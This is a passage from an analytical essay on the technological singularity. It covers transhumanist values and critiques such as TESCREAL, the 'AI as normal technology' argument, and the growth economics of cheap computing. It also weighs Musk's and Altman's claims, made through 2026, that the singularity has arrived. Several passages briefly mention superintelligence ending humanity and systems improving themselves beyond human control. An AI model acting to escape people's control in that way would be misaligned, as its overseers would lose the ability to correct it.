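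Adults may still come under pressure to modify themselves. Chambers and Earp's *Can Our Bodies Ever Be Good Enough?* discusses the philosopher Clare Chambers's view that people have a right to change their bodies, but also a right to live in a society that does not constantly tell them their bodies are wrong. Sandberg, quoted in The New Atlantis, recognises the problem and thinks morphological freedom requires a great deal of tolerance. But tolerance may not be enough. If most candidates for a job had improved their memories, someone who refused would still have the legal right to do so, but would have much less chance of being hired.

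Access to life extension is likely to be unequal at first. The richest Americans already live about a dozen years longer than the poorest, according to The New Yorker, and several billionaires have funded research on ageing. Transhumanists reply that treatments usually get cheaper, and that nobody bans heart surgery because some people can't afford it. This is a good reason not to ban life extension, but enhancement differs from heart surgery because someone who buys greater intelligence can use it to earn more and buy further improvements, so an early lead could grow. Bostrom argues that poor and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, but this is true only if they receive the treatment, as his model assumes.

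### Why some transhumanists became voices on AI danger

Anyone who expects superintelligence to be powerful enough to end ageing has reason to think it could also end humanity. Transhumanists took such machines seriously decades before most other people did, so some of them were also among the first to worry about them. Their values gave them another reason to worry. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* treats the extinction of intelligent life as the one catastrophe to avoid under all circumstances, because it would rule out every future that transhumanists hope for.

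According to More, early transhumanists mostly stressed the benefits because outsiders thought the technologies were impossible. As people increasingly accepted that they were possible, transhumanists paid more attention to what might go wrong. More welcomed this but complained that dwelling on catastrophe can make it seem inevitable. He wrote that even the transhumanists most concerned about risk at the time supported strong but cautious progress and believed that trying to block it would only increase the danger.

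Yudkowsky once tried to hasten superintelligence, but in 2025 he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They did so without rejecting transhumanism. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help manage its arrival. They would enhance people before building superintelligence, whereas Amodei expects AI to come first and make the advances in biology.

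Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about what a good future would contain than about how likely AI is to destroy it. Yudkowsky considers disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Under Bostrom's own model, it is also best never to launch if the risk is 99% and there is no prospect of safety progress. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait about 16 years, even though the model includes only people already born.

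## The case that the singularity is an ideology or a faith

Some critics ask why belief in superintelligence and hope for a posthuman future are common among people who build or write about AI. They look for the answer in religion, the history of eugenics and commercial interest.

### A story of salvation or apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared transhumanist writing with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts such as the books of Daniel and Revelation. According to Petr Mareš's *Technological Singularity* (2026), Geraci found four motifs in both. The table gives an example of each.

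| Motif | Apocalyptic texts | Writing on the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| A divided universe | God against the powers of evil | Intelligence against the limits of biology |
| Alienation | Believers suffer under foreign empires | People are trapped in bodies that age and die |
| A new world | A new heaven and a new earth | Intelligence spreads through the universe and turns matter into computers |
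| Immortality | The dead rise | People move their minds onto computers |

The evidence comes from the wording and structure of the books, especially those by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Mareš notes that in 1996 the young Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity the "interim meaning of life".

Mareš, who studies digital culture, reads the singularity as a myth with four parts: a prophecy, a crisis when humans lose their special position, a transformation, and salvation in a posthuman existence. By "myth" he means a story that gives people hope and direction, whether or not it is true. He counts forecasts of paradise and of extinction as two halves of the same myth. He writes that whether the singularity will occur is not what matters, though he calls Vinge's 1993 prediction "remarkably prescient".

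*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that warnings about AI are better evidence of ancient anxieties than of what policymakers should do. It describes a pattern in most predictions of a transformed world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who make superintelligence safe. Thelot also bases the conclusion on a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the apocalypse.

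This inference fails because true warnings can fit the pattern too. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut use of these gases, and the layer is now recovering. That story also has a careless present, a prophecy, a threat to life and a rescue guided by experts. The Wikipedia list is also weak evidence, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to add it.

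A better test of whether people hold their forecasts as a faith is how they treat evidence against them. Kurzweil does badly on this test because he kept his dates even though computing fell far behind the curve he drew in 2001. Vinge does better because he named signs that would lead him to bet against a singularity. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence but reversed his view on whether to hurry it.

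Vague terms can also make a prophecy hard to disprove. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are "all over the map". Some people mean a machine that matches human intelligence, and others mean a new form of superintelligent life. Anyone who predicts AGI without choosing a definition can claim success on the weakest one. This is a good reason to ignore such predictions, but not forecasts that state exactly what is expected and when.

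The writer Ozy Brennan replies more generally in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. If working together for a better world is enough to make a movement a religion, Brennan sees nothing sinister in that.

### TESCREAL and the descent from eugenics

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, explains the pursuit of AGI through the history of ideas. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

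Cosmism closely resembles Extropianism, and its adherents look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space. Rationalism here means a community founded by Yudkowsky whose members try to reason and decide better. Effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

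Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a vision of utopia that these movements share, and that this vision is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. The first eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres see transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics, whose supporters hope to improve people much faster through genetic engineering and other technologies. Anuja Jaiswal (2025), a human rights consultant, has summarised their paper.

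They conclude that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, its systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety protocols for such systems.

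Julian Huxley is the clearest link between eugenics and transhumanism, since he promoted both. An article from the University of Fribourg quotes him telling a symposium in 1962 that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that people's inherited qualities were getting worse. He called for new techniques of human reproduction to reverse this. The same article recalls that California sterilised more than 20,000 people under a eugenics law that it repealed only in 1979. In a 2002 essay on existential risks, Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures as a possible danger, although he expected other developments to make them irrelevant first.

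However, Huxley's direct influence on later transhumanists is hard to show. Transhumanists also defend people's right to choose their own enhancements, whereas California sterilised people without their free consent. That moral difference is important, but it doesn't fully answer Gebru and Torres. If most parents chose the same traits, they could produce much the same population as a government programme, and people without those traits might face more contempt.

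Brennan mainly objects that the TESCREAL label groups together people who disagree. Torres and Gebru apply it to both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, but Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of AI, while Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths.

Brennan accepts that the two men share some unusual assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much American Republicans and Democrats have in common. But a shared background does not make people responsible for each other's conclusions, and many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. In Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*, the transhumanist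 David Wood similarly objects that the label lets critics attribute the worst features of anyone in the group to everyone else.

Torres replies, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), that "TESCREAL" is just a name for the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley, and that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it. That definition makes the label fairer but doesn't establish how many people it fits. In its summary of the original paper, the organisation Globaia notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. A survey of why AI developers want to build AGI would be better evidence than the history of the ideas.

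Torres also argues that longtermists could justify harming people now for the sake of trillions of future people. Brennan answers that the dispute is really about facts, because anyone who thought AI might cause extinction within thirty years would worry about it, longtermist or not. Brennan is mostly right about extinction, but values still matter. In Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence, counting future people could change the answer from launching now to waiting fifty years.

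Values can also affect what counts as a catastrophe. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity. A fair and sustainable society that permanently stopped developing major new technology would then be in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war. Most people would not classify it that way, and critics are right to object to such a value judgement in an apparently technical term.

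Even proven descent from eugenics would not make a forecast false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation into statistics, and researchers now use correlation to detect discrimination. The critics' own intellectual ancestry does not refute them either. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their language about millenarianism to theological and political arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century.

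### Who benefits from the forecast

In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that some of the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from the people building it. He argues that these warnings serve their present interests. A company that may be about to create humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation before it makes a profit. If the technology could destroy the world, its makers can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. If less careful rivals might build it first, the company can describe moving fast as a form of caution.

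O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman soon returned, and most of the board left. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission to protect humanity gave way once it conflicted with the interests of capital. The episode shows that a safety-minded structure could not withstand that pressure, but not that the people who talked about the danger were insincere. Some of the directors who lost their seats had taken it very seriously.

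O'Sullivan's other charge is that talk of future machines draws attention away from present harms. His examples are warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates, content moderators who suffer psychological trauma, and police software that directs officers to particular neighbourhoods. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho likewise writes that fears of malicious superintelligence have "overshadowed" political and economic risks. But he thinks AI's effects could be unlike those of earlier automation, so he does not dismiss forecasts of radical change.

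The evidence that worry about existential risk crowds out worry about immediate harms is weak. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Legislators might behave differently, because they have limited time. O'Sullivan cites an American executive order that placed its strongest duties on the largest future models, but President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared.

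Commercial interest also can't explain why some of the companies' fiercest opponents share the forecast. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would destroy the companies' main business, and activists in the Pause AI movement also campaign for a halt. O'Sullivan could reply that even hostile warnings make the products sound powerful, which may be true but doesn't explain why people give them. Brennan points out that Torres rejects almost everything Yudkowsky hopes for and still supports a moratorium on AI research.

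An investor in AI gains from predictions of vast profits, but also from persuading governments that the dangers are imaginary and need no regulation. We therefore cannot tell which forecast someone will prefer just from knowing that they have money in AI.

### The dispute over replacing humanity

Critics of TESCREAL have long argued that its supporters want machines to replace humanity. In October 2026, a post by Elon Musk brought that accusation to a much larger audience. In late September, President Trump had signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk adopted the term and agreed to rename one of his companies to match.

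When another user remarked that Musk had been using the term since 2014, Musk replied on 5 October that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading the operating system, which then takes over. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes the start of Musk's 2014 post, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader", and *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) gives the rest in Spanish. In that post, Musk feared that humans might exist only to start up digital superintelligence, and thought this increasingly likely.

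*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took the new post to mean that superintelligence should replace our species. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "terrifying" and wrote that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's, said Musk had claimed that people were building a "successor species". Ball also mentioned Musk's suggestion that AI models might have moral status. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) quotes Musk's remark that it is wrong to be cruel to something that "believes it is experiencing pain".

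These readings go beyond what Musk wrote in the post. He presented the spread of superintelligence through space as a success, whereas he had earlier hoped that humans were not merely a means to superintelligence. That is a change of tone, and the metaphor suggests that humanity's part might end once the machines are running. But he didn't write that humans should die out, that machines should rule them, or that people could not travel to the stars as well. The phrase "successor species" is Ball's. Musk also continued to warn about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's report on the post (2026). One sentence on social media is too little evidence that he has a settled wish to replace humanity, although it is fair to ask him what he meant.

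Torres distinguishes AI successionists, who want autonomous machines to displace humans, from people who want humans to turn themselves into digital posthumans. Torres thinks most TESCREALists want the second, but calls both views "pro-extinctionist" because biological humans would probably disappear either way. Some transhumanists say that unmodified humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible because humans would be useless to the ruling posthumans and would use resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes.

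This is a serious worry, but Torres goes too far in saying that humans would "obviously" die out. People have driven many species to extinction, but they also spend money protecting animals that have no practical use. What happened to humans would depend on what the posthumans valued and how much power humans kept. "Extinction" also covers very different cases, since biological humanity would end without anyone being killed if everyone freely chose to become digital. Some people would still consider that a terrible loss.

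Torres's worry also requires beings powerful enough to displace humans. Someone who thinks such beings are centuries away has little reason to worry about either version, so the moral dispute is urgent only if the forecast is at least roughly right.

### How much motives count as evidence

A forecaster's motives affect how much weight their forecast deserves. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and then an AI executive tells you that it will. If executives would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to about 43%. But if they would say so 80% of the time even when it was false, because the prediction helps them raise money, your estimate should rise to only about 22%.

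O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason to use something like the second calculation, and the religious and historical critics offer similar reasons to discount enthusiasts' predictions. But discounting a prediction completely leaves you at the 20% you started with. To go lower, you need evidence about the technology, such as how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find. That evidence doesn't depend on why people want superintelligence. A company's interests may still affect which results it publishes, so outside tests are especially valuable.

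Mareš and O'Sullivan both say that their arguments do not depend on whether the predicted machines arrive. O'Sullivan does, however, think the prophecy is partly self-fulfilling, because it draws money and researchers into building larger models and away from other kinds of AI. If he is right, belief in rapid progress will speed up progress for as long as investors keep funding it, even if the belief began as a faith or a sales pitch.

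## The case that human institutions set the pace

Someone can accept nearly every prediction about AI's capabilities and still doubt that the world will change as quickly as AI improves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" for important technologies too, including electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations need time to learn how to use it.

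People can hold this view without predicting that AI will stop improving. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to the view, and that a breakthrough should not make anyone less so. The argument can therefore be tested with evidence about how people use AI, but not with benchmark scores.

### From an invention to a changed workplace

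Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a new method affects society into four stages. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps people | Capable models may still be unreliable |
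| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Surveys | Users have to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A model that passes the bar exam has completed only the first stage, because a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions. A law firm needs a product that rarely invents cases, and then lawyers who know when to trust it. Users can be slow to adopt a product even when it costs nothing extra to try. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The last stage can take longest because it often requires many people to agree. American air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although those involved know the drawbacks of delay.

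Narayanan's historical example is factory electrification. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery, according to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David. Electrification took about forty years to reach the halfway mark. Productivity growth then accelerated by five percentage points in the decade from 1919 to 1929.

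The delay had much to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts, so owners had to place the machines near the shafts, often on several floors. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which usually required a new single-storey factory and managers who knew how to run it.

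AI has some advantages over the electric motor. It reaches people through computers they already own, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made its spread slightly faster. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. But new companies still need licences, customers' trust and, in medicine, clinical trials.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

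In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI would not require "drastic policy interventions" or technical breakthroughs. They considered superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They said little about recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. In the September 2025 guide, they argued that a system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving recursive self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone did.

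Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put AI self-improvement first on the agenda of their new research organisation, STABL, and want early warning of it. But they doubt that it is close, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

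They also now write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". This concerns the reform of workplaces, professions and government, whereas their earlier remark about drastic measures concerned control of AI, so it isn't a direct reversal, but the emphasis has changed. Narayanan's slides summed up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

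The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles. AI executives who expect a century of progress within a few years take only AI's power seriously. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed take only the obstacles seriously. The missing group takes both seriously. On drug development, for example, its members would agree that clinical trials limit how much AI can speed up new treatments, then ask how regulators could make trials faster.

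That is a more useful question than whether trials are slow. It also makes the forecast of "decades" less certain, because the delay would be shorter if institutions reformed quickly.

### Why cheap computing need not bring fast growth

The Australian economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion by thinking about prices. He wrote a blog post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, in September 2005 and a fuller *Singularity draft review* the next month. He dismissed much of Kurzweil's book but took the trend in computing seriously, and asked what a thousandfold improvement over twenty years would do to the economy.

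Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost. Spending on them would dwindle, and the rest of the economy would keep growing slowly. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they already have in photography and communications, and more and more of the economy would grow as fast as computing does.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose computing is 4% of all spending, its price falls a thousandfold and total spending stays the same. A sector contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending, so the last column shows the final share multiplied by 41%, the yearly improvement in something that doubles every two years.

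| Elasticity | Computing bought | Final share of spending | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 0.13% | 0.05 percentage points |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | 4% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 1.2 | 4,000 times as much | 16% | 6.6 percentage points |

Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one. He suggested it might be, because exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains in tasks such as weather forecasting, a pattern Thorstad later cited. If every doubling of computing is worth the same amount to a buyer, the buyer does best by spending the same sum whatever the price, so the elasticity is exactly one.

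In 2005 Quiggin thought the true figure was a little above one, and unlike most of Kurzweil's critics he did not rule out unprecedented growth. His argument was more open than the title he gave the review when he reprinted it in October 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed*. He posted it again on 29 November, as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction about tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. He now finds it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone. In that case, most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. Investors are counting on the other outcome, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) suggests that the trillion-dollar investment may pay off only if productivity nearly triples.

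Quiggin links to a chart that shows spending on tokens flattening. If spending is flat while tokens get much cheaper, people must be buying more at about the rate the price falls. That suggests an elasticity near one, which is the boundary between the two outcomes, so it doesn't favour either.

The elasticity can also change. When computing could only do calculations, it competed for a small part of most companies' budgets. A system that can do a whole job competes for wages, which make up most of national income. Quiggin accepts that superintelligent agents would let AI take over the economy. His argument shows that falling prices are not enough to cause explosive growth, but growth still depends partly on what the machines can do.

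### Weak links

Economists have since built the same idea into growth models. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, and they call the scarce tasks weak links. If software made up 2% of the economy's work and suddenly needed none, people could move to the other 98%, but output would rise by only about 2%. As with Thorstad's bottlenecks, automating 90% of the work would raise output only tenfold, but automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

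Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American history. According to the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, which the blog Marginal Revolution posted in February 2026, growth in the model accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

These numbers depend on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) points out that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 even in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come much earlier. We can learn from history how strongly weak links held back growth, but not when a new kind of machine will remove them.

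### Adoption, profit, employment and productivity

Current figures mostly fit the view that AI use spreads faster than its effects. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

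AI has affected profits less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

There has been no general collapse in employment either. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people every month. Layoff counts don't capture companies that hire fewer people, however, and Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

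Productivity is harder to measure because official statistics don't separate out AI's contribution. Narayanan's slides use an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. The survey is more than two years old and models have improved greatly since, so the effect could now be considerably larger.

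The same survey suggests that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. In 1899, about seventeen years after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. Less than two years after the launch of ChatGPT, AI was assisting with up to 3.5% of working hours. The two measures aren't equivalent, because assisting with work is less than doing it, but the difference in speed is large enough that a forty-year delay looks too long.

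### The companies that adopt their own tools

Slow adoption in other industries need not slow AI research. A few companies build the leading models, and their engineers can use a new one before anyone else. They know how it works, need no regulator's permission to change how they write code, and stand to gain a lead over their rivals. If they can use AI to build better AI, it hardly matters to them whether hospitals and law firms have caught up. The rest of the world could face far more capable systems before it has adapted to today's.

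Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* therefore asks whether developers could build artificial general intelligence in an "ivory tower". Narayanan thinks adoption limits invention too, because models have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. This is persuasive for medicine and management, where the lessons come from what happens to patients and businesses, but less so for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. AI research includes both kinds of work and has its own bottlenecks.

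*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, objects that AI could affect society gradually without resembling earlier technologies. The objection is correct, and self-improvement is the clearest difference, since people did not use electric motors to design better ones.

Even if the companies' research sped up greatly, the outside world would still delay many of the benefits, but it might not delay the harms. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow growth but make sabotage more effective, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI improves its care, whereas a criminal attacking its computers needs only a working tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has many chances to intervene because risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, but the hospital has no control over what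 its attacker deploys.

### What each side would expect by 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid detailed scenarios. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI research quickly leads to superintelligence. When its team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. For 2030, their argument implies that many more people will use AI, that much more of their work will be directing and checking it, and that economic growth will stay within its historical range or not far above it.

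Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who expect much more from the technology, reach a similar forecast for growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15%, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade.

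*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, works out what different rates of progress would mean for the United States in 2030. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The scenarios are illustrative, but they show how far apart the two sides' expectations are.

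Slow growth in 2030 would not by itself prove that institutions set the pace, because AI might have improved less than expected, or a research explosion might have begun too recently to affect the economy. The clearest test would be the growth rate after AI systems had been able to do most office jobs cheaply and reliably for several years. Growth still below 5% would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and growth above 10% would be strong evidence against it.

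## What public figures mean when they say the singularity has come

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both said that the singularity has already begun, though economists disagree about how fast the economy will grow by 2030. Both men run companies that develop AI, so they see new systems before the public does, but they also profit when investors believe that great changes are close. Readers can assess each statement by asking which of the three senses of "singularity" it uses (accelerating change, an event horizon or an intelligence explosion), what evidence the speaker offered, and what would show that he was wrong.

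### Musk on the event horizon

On 23 February 2025 Musk wrote on X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity," but gave no evidence in the post. According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*, he means the point when AI surpasses human intelligence. The article also quotes a 2023 interview in which he said it was "very difficult to predict" what would happen then. Together, these remarks come close to Vinge's sense of the word.

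The metaphor is ambiguous, however. Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole because nobody outside can see in, but an event horizon is also a boundary that nothing can cross back over. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reads Musk's post in this second sense in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, where he describes the horizon as a point of no return, reached when a system can improve itself without people. Musk's post could therefore mean that people can no longer foresee the future or that they can no longer stop it. Musk gave no date, so no single event could refute him, though the claim gets weaker with every year that AI fails to surpass people.

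Musk has made several similar announcements since. Windows Central reported that, at the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said we were "at the beginning of an immense intelligence explosion", which is Good's sense. In February 2026 he said that a social network for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, was the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In July 2026 he wrote, "We are in the Singularity." These statements were prompted by a new product, a website and a list of recent advances, none of which measures how much AI contributes to making better AI.

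### Altman on the takeoff

Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman wrote that existing tools would help people build better AI systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while acknowledging that it was different from an AI system rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, which is a stronger claim than he made. The rest of the essay is mostly about accelerating change.

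His evidence was that some scientists already said they were two or three times more productive than before AI. People often misjudge their own productivity, and even a real gain of that size would not be a takeoff if it happened only once. If AI doubles researchers' output and then stops improving it, ten years of work takes five, and progress stays at that rate. In a takeoff, the rate keeps rising because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

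Altman also made two checkable predictions in the essay. He thought that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The first has come true, most clearly in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. Altman therefore predicted AI's abilities more accurately than many of his critics did. But a system can make discoveries without speeding up AI research, so this success does not show that a takeoff had started in 2025. Evidence that AI research had continued at its earlier pace would count against his claim that it had.

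### In the singularity, then on the eve of it

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". He expected it to be "hugely positive". The reported remarks include no definition or measurement, so it is hard to tell which sense he meant.

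Journalists gave their own definitions. ABC News defined the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself. Fortune defined it as AI that surpasses humans, but a month earlier it had published Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2026), which suggests that Altman did not think this had happened yet. The Jerusalem Post defined it as the moment when AI gets better results than people can. It quoted Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, who thought the singularity might have arrived because AI had solved mathematical problems that people could not.

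Romano's test is at least clear, and AI has passed it. But if outperforming people in one difficult field were enough, the singularity would have come when Deep Blue won at chess in 1997. Romano was also less enthusiastic than Altman, and warned in Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) that people may need months or years to verify results that a model produces in seconds.

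Altman described the timing differently in a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December 2026. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He offered more evidence this time, saying correctly that current models can already make discoveries. He predicted that the next generation could use large amounts of computing and some kind of feedback from data to invent things that were previously impossible, from new chips to space elevators.

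Altman also said that the future had become harder to predict. In the Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately and that people in 2020 could still see roughly what 2025 would be like, but that he could not confidently predict 2029. This is a mild version of the event horizon thesis. It is also his most testable claim, because it would be wrong if forecasts made now for 2029 turned out to be as accurate as earlier three-year forecasts.

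Altman's comparison probably makes the past look too predictable, because what happened by 2020 seems easier to predict in hindsight than it was. Kurzweil had thought about the subject more than almost anyone, and his 1999 forecasts for 2019 did badly. To show that foresight is getting worse, Altman would need to compare forecasts that people wrote down at the time.

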